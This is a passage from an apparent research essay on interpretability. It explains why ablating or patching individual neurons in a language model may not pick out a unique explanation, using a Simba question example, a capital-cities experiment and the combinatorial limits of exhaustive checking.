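These alternatives need not be duplicates. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 4 points and each of the 12 neurons can reduce that margin by 1.5. Any three of them together will change the answer, whatever information they carry. The measurements fit this explanation fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and alternatives were common when the margin was below 4 (13 of 15 cases) and rarer when it was higher (4 of 13). However, Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. Activations from an unrelated question also reduced the margin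 substantially, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than information about Simba.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons again had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. In the terms used for ReLU students, these neurons were close to constant neurons. An interpreter who ran only the first test might have concluded that they were specific to Paris.

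Individual neurons may also be too small a unit for explaining a whole task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, as they should, but also vary between inputs within a task. Circuits made of larger components are stable across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks.

The exhaustive checks that made the XOR result clear are not feasible for large networks. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, but 100 have more than 10³⁰, and a single layer of a language model has thousands of neurons. Researchers can still show that a test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation by finding two that pass it. To show that only one explanation passes, they would need either a theorem about gated neurons and attention or a way to exclude the alternatives without listing them.
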